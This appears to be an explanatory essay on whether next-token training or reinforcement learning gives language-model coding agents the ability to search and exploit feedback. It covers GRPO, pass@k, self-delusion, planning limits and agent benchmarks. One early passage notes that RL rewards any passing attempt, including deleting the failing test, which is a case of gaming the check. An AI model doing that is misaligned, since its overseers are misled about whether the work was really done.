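# Can next-token training alone produce new agent behaviour, or is reinforcement learning needed?

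## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. They then usually train it to imitate chosen examples of good work. More recently they have added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many of these models now work as agents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. In practice an agent is a model plus a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and calls the model again.

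The question is which of these stages gives a model the ability to act in ways nobody demonstrated. The ability that matters most here is to try alternatives, learn from feedback which of them works, and then rely on it. We call this search-and-exploit competence.

### A failing test

Suppose a test in a web shop's code fails because an invoice total is one cent too high. The fault might lie in how the code rounds tax, whether it subtracts the discount before or after adding tax, or how it converts currency. A coding agent can read the files, edit them and run the test again. One attempt sampled from the model is called a rollout, and the full record of that attempt, including every command and everything the computer returned, is called a trajectory.

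Pretraining is the stage of predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in that very large body of text. The text includes many failing tests, in bug reports, terminal logs and the histories of public code. Where a document shows an error like the shop's, pretraining teaches the model to give a high probability to whatever came next in that document, which may have been the right repair, a wrong one, or a comment that offered no repair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simpler example: after "What is the capital of France?", a newly pretrained model might ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, which would be a good continuation of a list of questions. Some developers add mid-training, a later stretch of next-token training on selected data, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The base model is the model before the reinforcement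 learning under discussion.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still next-token training, but on chosen examples, such as trajectories in which a skilled engineer opened the tax module, corrected the rounding and saw the test pass. SFT trains the model to give high probability to each token of those steps. The model gets no credit for a different patch that repairs the invoice equally well, because the engineer did not write it. SFT on agent trajectories is called imitation learning, and it is also called distillation when the examples come from a stronger model.

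Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example of the repair. The model makes its own attempts, and a program runs the test at the end of each one, scoring it 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. All passing attempts earn the same score, including those that use methods no engineer would have thought of, or methods no engineer would want, such as deleting the test, if the checking program allows it. Researchers call RL with this kind of scoring reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. RLVR best suits mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests, since a program can check both.

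### The two objectives

Pretraining and SFT minimise the same quantity, the next-token loss. In Lambert's notation it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that position, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to $x_t$. It is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the sum of these losses. For agent trajectories, developers can restrict the sum to the tokens that the agent wrote, so that the model learns to issue commands but not to generate the computer's replies.

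RL maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ instead. The basic update, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule for choosing an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, and $\tau$ is a trajectory sampled from it. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ determines how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. It is positive when the attempt did better than a baseline and negative when it did worse. In the simplest case, the baseline is the average reward of recent attempts. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

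The two formulas are similar in that both raise the log-probability of tokens in a text. The next-token loss uses text from another source and weights every token equally, whereas the policy gradient uses text the model generated and weights it by the outcome. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the policy gradient is next-token training on the model's own attempts that passed. Adding a baseline also makes the failed attempts less likely, which imitation does not do. But an update can act directly only on actions that appeared in some rollout, and much of the later argument concerns the consequences of this limit.

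Most of the experiments on this question use one version of the update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same task with each other. For each task the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and rollout $i$ gets the advantage

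$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this same number. Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the model, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

If two of eight rollouts on the invoice test pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every command in the passing rollouts becomes more likely, including the useless ones as well as the decisive edit. The useless ones average out only over many groups of rollouts. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the reward signal, even if one rollout came close to passing.

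### Searching in training and searching at work

RL is itself a search. One rollout for the invoice test might change the rounding and another the order of discount and tax, and the update makes whichever change passed more likely. An agent can also search while it works, with its weights fixed. For example, it can change the rounding, undo the edit when the test fails, then move the discount and keep that version when the test passes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in agents, also distinguish searching over possible steps with frozen weights from using reward to optimise the weights.

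Either kind of search can occur without the other. If rounding is the cause of the bug in most of the training tasks, RL may search during training yet produce an agent that goes straight to the rounding and gives up when that fails. Conversely, an agent with frozen weights may try three repairs in one session and start from nothing in the next, because what it learned was only in the text of the first session. Search-and-exploit competence is an ability the agent has while working on a task. Experiments have to determine whether search in training produces it, or whether next-token training on records of people searching is enough.

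Searching during a task also differs from making more attempts at it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent with a search tool has to find the director's name first, because the second query depends on the result of the first. If the agent is limited to one query per attempt, even a thousand attempts won't help unless it already knows the name from training. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure agents by both the number of independent attempts and the number of rounds of interaction within each attempt.

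### What "new" can mean

People who disagree about whether RL produces new behaviour often mean different things by "new". A behaviour may be absent from the demonstrations, meaning that no trajectory in the fine-tuning data shows it. It may be beyond sampling, meaning that the base model would not produce it in any feasible number of attempts. Or it may depend on a missing primitive, meaning that the model lacks one of the individual skills from which it builds longer solutions. The coding agent provides examples of behaviour that is new in one of these senses but not in another.

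| What the agent does | Absent from the demonstrations? | Beyond sampling from the base model? | Rests on a missing primitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests old versions of the code, halving the range each time, to find the edit that broke the invoice; the base model does this in one attempt out of 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Chains five familiar moves, each of which the base model makes at the right moment 4% of the time | Yes | Yes | No |
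| Repeats a five-move repair of that kind from a stronger model's trajectory | No | Yes | No |
| Decodes a log format that appears nowhere in its training text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, if the moves are independent, the whole chain occurs with probability $0.04^5$, or about once in ten million attempts. Each move is familiar, but in practice no one would see the base model produce the whole chain. It is correct to call the chain old, judging by the skills it uses, or new, judging by what the model can deliver. The third row shows why a demonstration doesn't prove that the base model could already do something. Through imitation, a model can learn behaviour outside the range of what it would sample on its own, provided that someone else has already produced that behaviour.

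### Counting attempts

To test whether a behaviour lies beyond sampling, researchers sample. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on program translation and gave the estimator that later studies use. If a model's true success rate on a problem is $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so the experimenter draws $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ that succeed, and computes

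$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts, picked from the $n$, that contain no success. The benchmark score is the average result over all problems. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem.

Putting the observed rate $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the first formula is simpler, but the result is too low on average. Suppose one of 200 attempts succeeds. The first formula gives a pass@100 of 39%, while the estimator gives 50%, because half of the possible sets of 100 attempts include the success. If the true rate is 0.5%, the correct value is 39%, but the estimator is still correct on average. At that rate, about 37% of experiments find no success in 200 attempts and report zero by either method, and the estimator's higher values in the remaining experiments make up for those zeros.

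A rate of 0.5% is a realistic one. Among the problems that Chen and colleagues print is a short function that undoes a scrambling of letters in groups of three, and a single attempt by their largest model passed its tests with probability 0.005. At that rate,

$$\text{pass@}256 = 1 - 0.995^{256} \approx 0.72$$

A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The same calculation applies to training. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 rollouts per question, so at that success rate only about 27% of groups contain any success, and the other 73% provide no reward signal. When a group contains exactly one success, that success gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, and that some researchers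 omit the division for that reason.

The capability boundary, a concept closely related to pass@k, is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. The formal definition from Zhai and colleagues omits this essential number and places a problem inside the boundary if the chance of solving it stays above zero as attempts increase without limit. Taken literally, this includes nearly every problem, since a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, however small. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even picking tokens at random would find the right solution with an astronomically large $k$. Experiments therefore limit the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues use 64, and Yue and colleagues use up to about 1,024.

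The number of attempts an experimenter allows affects the result. Suppose the base model solves the invoice problem in 0.5% of attempts and RL raises that to 5%. With 64 attempts each, the base model has a 27% chance of solving it at least once and the trained model a 96% chance, so an experimenter will often record a newly solvable problem. With 1,024 attempts, the base model's chance is above 99%, so the problem will almost certainly no longer look new. Such a change is sharpening, meaning that training has made an existing solution more likely without adding a new one. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a low temperature (a setting that favours the most likely tokens) when it had one attempt, and at a much higher temperature when it had a hundred, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A boundary measured at a single temperature may therefore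 be narrower than the model's real one. A related quantity, coverage, is the total probability that a model already gives to complete successful solutions, which can be tiny without being zero.

### Three answers, and why products cannot choose between them

The literature offers three answers. The first is that prediction at sufficient scale is enough, because a model that predicts records of people acting and searching well enough must be able to act and search itself. The second is that RL only sharpens what the model learned from prediction, as Yue and colleagues conclude about current methods. The third is that RL is needed for competence the base model lacks, as Zhai and colleagues conclude for tasks where each step depends on the last. Zhai and colleagues also point out that the answer affects where money and effort should go. If the base model limits what RL can achieve, they should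 go to pretraining and data. If it doesn't, they should go to better RL and better exploration.

Studying a good commercial coding agent can't settle the question, because the agent has been through every stage of training and its skill at repairing invoices could come from any of them. According to Lambert's account of how companies train their models, leading models by 2026 pass through many rounds of training, and their developers have not published the full details. Where the details are public, they show that models trained in one stage supply examples for another. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers first fine-tuned on more than 100,000 samples drawn from an earlier model that they had trained with RL. They then ran RL, used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 further samples for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with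 RL again. Behaviour that such a model learned by imitating examples may therefore have originated in RL.

Controlled comparisons work better. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of a model on expert trajectories for 200 problems and another with GRPO on the same problems, then tested both against the original. Their starting model had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the word "base" needs care. Yue and colleagues start from purely pretrained models in mathematics but from tuned ones in programming. One of the tuned models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the "before RL" model in that comparison already reflected DeepSeek-R1's RL training.

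## What can predicting text teach a model about acting?

For several years before anyone ran those comparisons, people argued on theoretical grounds about whether prediction is enough. The main objection is that a learner that never experiences the consequences of its choices can't learn much beyond what its teachers knew.

### The case for prediction

In the log of an engineer repairing the invoice test, the next command depends on what she wants, what she suspects and which edits have just failed. A model can't reliably predict that command from the wording alone, so training pushes it to represent her goal and her state of knowledge in some form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the general claim that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes that produced it, which the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2023) repeats in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.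 This claim is about what good prediction requires, and it leaves open how much of those processes a real model recovers and whether the model can use what it recovers to act.

Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human text need not level off at human ability. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the factors has to factorise. Similarly, scientists can run an experiment and write down the result, while a model predicting their paper has to work out what the result would be. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and a model can keep lowering its next-token loss by improving past the human level. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that GPT models have passed that level, and expects them to fail at factorising large numbers. Commenters on the post added that knowing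 the minimum of a loss function is little help in predicting how close a particular system will come to it.

According to *Janus Simulators*, an essay on a September 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, the post argued that a GPT model is something like a set of rules for how text unfolds, and that the characters in the text pursue goals. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined something different: agents with their own goals, oracles that answer questions or genies that carry out orders. In Janus's account, the same weights will continue a careful engineer's log in one session and a hopeless engineer's in the next. This explains how goal-directed behaviour could come from a model that nobody rewarded for reaching goals, but it doesn't make the behaviour good, because training rewards an accurate continuation of the hopeless log just as much.

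*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against dismissing language models as mere predictors, because the label describes only one level of the system, and at that level people are predictors too, of their next sensation. This rebuts a bad argument against prediction but is not evidence in its favour. There is some evidence that predicting actions improves with scale much as predicting words does. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) found the same types of power law in imitation learning as in language modelling. But a lower loss on recorded actions means that the model more closely matches whoever was recorded, and it may not act any better as a result.

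### The case for learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on RL, think there is a limit to what a model can learn by predicting human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent standard, but argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are, by definition, missing from what people have written. They give the example of an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and an agent that can't do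 the same will repeat the errors of its sources.

For the same reason, Silver and Sutton distrust rewards that come from a person judging an answer before anyone has tried it. An agent can't discover a strategy that its judge underrates. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world, such as an exam result or a material's tensile strength. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through RL with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof supports the claim that experience can add to imitation, but since it began with human proofs, it doesn't show that experience can replace imitation.

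The next-token loss itself supplies another argument. Averaged over texts $x$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log P_\theta(x)\right] = H(\mathcal{D}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

The model's prediction loss has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the text, which no training can reduce. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. Better prediction therefore brings the model closer to what people write, including their mistakes, and people have not written anything superhuman. Even if a model had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it should still continue "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" with something like "not yet known", because that is how people continue such sentences. Fine-tuning the model to answer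 questions only changes which distribution it matches.

This argument is right about the model's most likely output but weaker on what the model knows, because a body of text contains more information than the best single document in it. For example, one person's description of a tax rule and another's description of a rounding function may together imply a bug that neither person noticed, and a model that has learned both could be able to find it. However, text alone often fits many explanations equally well. An experimenter can rule some of them out by intervening, while a model that only reads depends on reports of interventions other people have made.

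Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that reward-based training should replace next-token pretraining. They argue that most text gives conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a model can lower its loss by learning superficial correlations, which later RL can't easily correct. As a precedent, they cite AlphaZero, which started from random moves and surpassed AlphaGo, which had learned from human Go games before learning from play. They repeated the comparison on a 9×9 board, using games by the top 100 players for the imitation stage, and report that imitation restricted later exploration.

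They also tested six language models on small tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules of each language in the prompt. In a language with only eight commands, o1, an OpenAI model with extensive RL training, printed a two-letter word correctly in 64% to 71% of trials, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. None of the other five got above 13%. In the second language, whose programs run along paths on a grid, o1 did slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o at the same task and failed every problem on Fibonacci numbers and factorials. Since o1 was pretrained on text, its one clear win is evidence for adding RL to pretraining, but they propose starting with RL.

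Starting with RL is also much harder for language than for Go. A random game of Go still produces a winner, which gives the model something to learn from, but a random string of words almost never completes a task such as repairing an invoice. Han and colleagues concede that RL from scratch is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, and suggest beginning with synthetic tasks that use far fewer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents never progressed from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data seemed to offer a way to do so. Imitating human text may narrow what a language model explores later, but without it the model would almost never earn a first reward.

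### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that even a model that perfectly predicts people's actions can go wrong when it takes over from them and chooses the actions itself.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the training records, an expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. The records include which box was opened and what it contained, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly gives each box a probability of one half before anyone acts. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly raises the probability that the prize is there to one. But if the model chooses the box itself, by sampling from its own prediction, and picks box 1, it still gives the prize a probability of one, because whoever opened box 1 in the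 training records found the prize, even though the true chance is now one half.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact (the prize's location), $a$ the action and $o$ what the action revealed. The update that suits an expert's action and the one that suits the model's own are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

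The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action taken without knowledge of $\theta$. The second formula drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ because the model's choice of action is no evidence of where the prize is. The model can still learn from the action's results. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of treating the choice itself as evidence.

Opening the box would expose the error at once, but with noisy feedback the error can persist. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit, which is a row of five slot machines. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. By the second formula, its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. By the first, it rises to 33%, because the expert's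 preference for the best arm outweighs the loss. Ortega and colleagues print three 20-round runs for the first kind of update. In one, arm 1 was best, but the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. It settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With the correct update, it favoured the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the calculation doesn't depend on them.

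This matters for search-and-exploit competence because a deluded agent relies on an option before testing it. In the web shop's logs, an engineer may go straight to the rounding code because a colleague told her over lunch that it was the cause. A coding agent that opens the same file produces a log that looks like hers. If it treats the resemblance as evidence that rounding is at fault, it will grow more confident and may keep editing that code while the test keeps failing.

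Ortega and colleagues describe some ways around the problem. The two updates nearly agree when observations reveal a lot about the hidden fact, so a detailed error message could correct the coding agent's mistake. They agree exactly when there is no hidden fact. The model can therefore learn safely from logs by engineers who knew no more than it does, and those logs show real searching. An expert can also correct the model during training: the model acts, the expert states what he or she would have done at that point, and the model is trained to predict the expert's choice. This is still next-token training, but on situations that the model's own actions created. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues had no general solution for a fixed collection of demonstrations with unknown hidden facts, and they point out that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help.

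RL avoids this difficulty because the model learns from its own attempts, where it can't act on a tip it never received. It also gets less reward if it habitually trusts untested choices.

### Planning ahead under teacher forcing

Next-token training can fail to teach a model a good plan, as Bachmann and Nagarajan show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They consider this a more serious problem than the familiar complaint that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time, but the model may still have learned a good plan and be executing it badly. In that case, a program that checks each step and backtracks could correct its mistakes.

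The cause is teacher forcing, which means that during training the model predicts each token of an answer given all the correct earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan's test task uses a graph in which several separate paths lead outward from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which lies at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. This is easy to do by working backward from the goal, since each node has only one node before it.

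Training goes wrong in two steps. First, the model learns to find every node after the first one on the path without planning. The input includes the correct previous node, which has only one outward connection, so the model can look up the next node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Second, once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn more only from choosing the first node. That choice requires tracing the whole path back from the goal, and tracing only part of it doesn't lower the loss. If the model could use any of ten operations at each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations would give the right answer.

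The experiments confirmed both steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ paths, the models chose the right path about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed the path from that node correctly to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

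The failure disappears after small changes to the training. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backward, even models without pretraining solved the task, so ordinary next-token training was enough once the text was in the right order. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the original order but trained the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. With two paths, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one assignment has to satisfy many conditions, next-token training reached 10% and predicting seven tokens reached 87%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. The trained models still wrote one token at a time, so the weakness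 came from the training objective rather than from generating text that way.

Next-token training doesn't fail on every planning task. When Huang and colleagues used a tree that branches at every node, so that the cheat no longer worked, its results improved with more data and larger models. Training a model to predict several tokens may also make it worse at predicting the very next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports this effect in a test on stories.

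The reward in RL would not by itself fix the path-finding failure. A model that has learned the cheat succeeds or fails on its first node, and a reward of 0 or 1 only indicates whether that node was right, which the training example already showed. The useful difference is that RL usually lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studied planning without written steps, so it used next-token training instead of RL. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard their result as compatible with earlier proofs that next-token training can learn such multi-step tasks when the text spells out the steps first.

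### What a predictor can do beyond its data

The argument from the text's distribution is about what a predictor will usually write, so it doesn't directly limit what a larger system can produce by sampling from the predictor, prompting it or running it in a loop.

Sampling can produce text that no document contains, such as a rare chain of five familiar moves. For the rare successes to be useful, someone has to recognise them, and the test they use adds information that was missing from the text. Experiments can show whether training on selected or combined examples lets a model outperform the people who supplied them.

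A prompt selects part of the distribution the model has learned. Opening the log with a description of an expert engineer should get better repairs than opening it with a beginner's apology, up to about the level of the experts in the training data. A prompt meant to get even better repairs, such as a heading from a textbook of 2080, mostly resembles science fiction. Ortega and colleagues identify another problem with prompting for success. Suppose we write in the log's heading that the first edit fixed the invoice. In real logs with that heading, the engineer probably knew the cause. The agent doesn't know it, but because it has assumed success, it will treat whatever edit it samples as the right one. This is the same mistake as in the prize-or-frog example, except that it comes from conditioning on a goal instead of an action.

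Running the model in a loop can give it information that its training text doesn't contain. Silver and Sutton accept that a language model which adds tokens to its own context can, conceptually, carry out any algorithm, but they object that this covers only its internal computation and leaves it cut off from the world. A coding agent's scaffold partly answers that objection, because every test result comes from outside the model and may be something nobody has written down. An agent that has learned only the procedure of binary search from its training text can test old versions of the shop's code, halving the range each time, and identify an edit that no training document mentions.

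In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define RL to include any algorithm that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether it adapts in its weights or "in-context based on feedback from the environment". By that standard, a pretrained model that tries three repairs and keeps the one that works is learning from experience, even if its developers never gave it a reward. Their case against human data therefore does not settle where a model gets the ability to learn within a session.

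## What did agent benchmarks show between 2022 and 2024?

From 2022, researchers could test whether real models behave like the agent that tries three repairs and keeps the one that works. They gave language models tasks in simulated shops, households, websites and code repositories, and counted how many the models completed. Scores rose steeply over the next three years, but developers were changing the scaffolds and every stage of training at the same time.

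### Prompting without further training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model trained only to predict text. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the prompt contained one or two complete trajectories for a similar task. People had written these examples and included short thoughts, such as where to look for an object next. The model could then write its own thoughts between actions. A thought doesn't affect the environment, but it stays in the context and so influences what the model does next.

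One of the tests Yao and colleagues used was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. In a typical task, the player has to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp, using commands such as "go to coffeetable 1". A game can have more than 50 locations, so the player has to search, and it helps to know where people usually keep lamps. On 134 new games, PaLM's success rate averaged 57% over six versions of the prompt and reached 71% with the best one. BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, reached 37% in the best of eight runs. But BUTLER was a weak baseline. Yao and colleagues mention a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER after training on only 3,553 tasks, but they left it out of the comparison because it had learned all six task types together. Their results include no human score for ALFWorld.

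The other environment was WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. The agent is told, for example, to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to search, open product pages, choose options and buy. PaLM bought a fully correct product in 40% of 500 tests. An agent trained on 1,012 human trajectories succeeded 29.1% of the time, and one that then received RL on 10,587 further instructions succeeded 28.7% of the time. However, RL raised the average score, which gives partial credit for matching some of the requirements, from 59.9 to 62.4. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time, and *Reflect before Act* (2025) reports 50% for average shoppers.

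PaLM's results show that next-token training and a worked example can be enough for a model to act over many steps. They are poor evidence against RL, because the RL-trained shopping agent was a different and far smaller model. Prompting results also depended heavily on model size. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ReAct-style prompting scores 31.2% on ALFWorld and 19.5% on WebShop, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version scores 12.8% and 11.3%. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports difficulty reproducing the original ALFWorld results.

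PaLM did worst at exploring and revising its searches, the kind of behaviour at issue here. Human experts in WebShop looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often, and Yao and colleagues concluded that prompted models still found this hard. They saw a related weakness on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Of the failed attempts they examined, 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, which disrupted the reasoning and made it hard for the model to recover. Another 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model repeated the same thought and action without leaving the loop. Allowing more than seven steps did not improve the results. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most likely token contributed to the loops, so some of the weakness may have come from how tokens were chosen.

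The thoughts helped mainly by dividing a task into parts and keeping track of them. On ALFWorld, the best score was 45% without thoughts and 53% with thoughts that only described the current state and what remained to be done. The human examples in the prompt also showed how to search a room, so even PaLM's successful searches followed a pattern from those examples.

### Harder tasks and a large gap to people

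In 2023 researchers built tests closer to office work, and the best models did badly on them. *WebArena* (2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. A program checks whether the agent achieved the requested result. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models in eight text-only environments, because most earlier agent benchmarks covered only one environment.

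*GAIA* (2023) contains 450 questions at three levels of difficulty. Each has one clear answer, but finding it may require web browsing, several tools and reading images or other files. According to scores collected in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), people answered 91% correctly, GPT-4 alone 4%, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for ChatGPT) 14.6%. On the hardest level, people scored 87.3% and GPT-4 scored zero even with plugins. The plugin result was generous because the researchers chose suitable plugins by hand for each question. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that ran GPT-4 in a loop, scored only 5%, so repeated turns alone helped little.

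The benchmark closest to the invoice example is *SWE-bench* (2023), which draws 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a reported fault, and has to edit the code to fix it, often in several files. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. There is no timed human score, but programmers had already resolved each of the reported faults.

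OpenAI later had people check the problems and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), this set corrects for vague problem descriptions and for tests that rejected good solutions or demanded needlessly specific code. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 30.7% on it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The rise from 2% to 31% overstates the improvement, because the second score is on a set that excludes many unfair problems. Still, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 2 had no announced large-scale RL on reasoning. All three had been through SFT and RL from human feedback, so they were no longer purely predictive models like PaLM.

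### Two measures that span the change

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first publicly available model trained with large-scale RL to write out long reasoning before it answers. It is difficult to compare with earlier models on a single benchmark, because most benchmarks are either too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes an index that allows such comparisons by combining nearly 40 benchmarks. Not all of these benchmarks test agents.

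Such an index estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from the same set of results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics benchmarks. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Two models can be compared even if they took partly different tests, as long as enough results overlap. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

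The second measure expresses ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. They work at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR pays specialists to do the tasks and records how long they need, or estimates the time where it has no such record. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task length that model $a$ completes with probability $p$ is

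$$p\text{-TH} = h_a\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta_a}$$

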